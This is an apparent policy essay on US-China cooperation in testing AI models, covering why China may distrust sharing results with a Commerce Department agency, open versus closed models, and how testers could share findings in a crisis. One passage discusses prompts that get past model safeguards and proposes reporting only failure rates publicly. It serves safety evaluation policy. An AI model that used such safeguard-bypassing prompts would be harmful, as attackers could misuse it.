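China has reason to fear that the United States would use evaluation results against it, much as Iran feared that inspectors' findings would guide bombers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, August 2026) sets out an American policy for Chinese models that rejects both a general ban and inaction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report on the Chinese site Huxiu. A few days before a November conference in Wuzhen, the US government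 ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese company DeepSeek from their systems (People's Daily Online, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026).

The problem is worse because the American testing body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. A Chinese institute that reported a 4 percent failure rate to CAISI would be giving the figure to the department most likely to use it. The United States could name another counterpart, or promise in writing not to use the results in sanctions, but China could not check that American officials kept the promise.

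But refusing to cooperate would protect China less than it protects Iran. Iran can hide its uranium, whereas American testers can download an open Chinese model and look for faults themselves. A parallel test of open models would add little to what the Commerce Department can already find out. The fear is better founded for closed models, and American companies have more of those to protect. Each side could give its closed models code names, and the hashes would still allow a later check if both agreed.

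Attackers threaten both the United States and China, and a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards gives them a ready-made way to misuse the model. Canada's institute, in guidance that UK AISI summarises, advises evaluators to be open about their methods but to withhold such prompts, along with test data on weapons and hacking. American and Chinese testers could follow the same rule by reporting how often a kind of safeguard failed and sending the details only to the company that could fix it.

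In a crisis over Taiwan, either government could still end the exchange in a day, and neither would suffer much at first. The latest results would go out of date within months as companies replaced the models. When talks resumed, the testers would need new prompts and new results, but they could keep the sample size, formula and definition of failure they had already negotiated.
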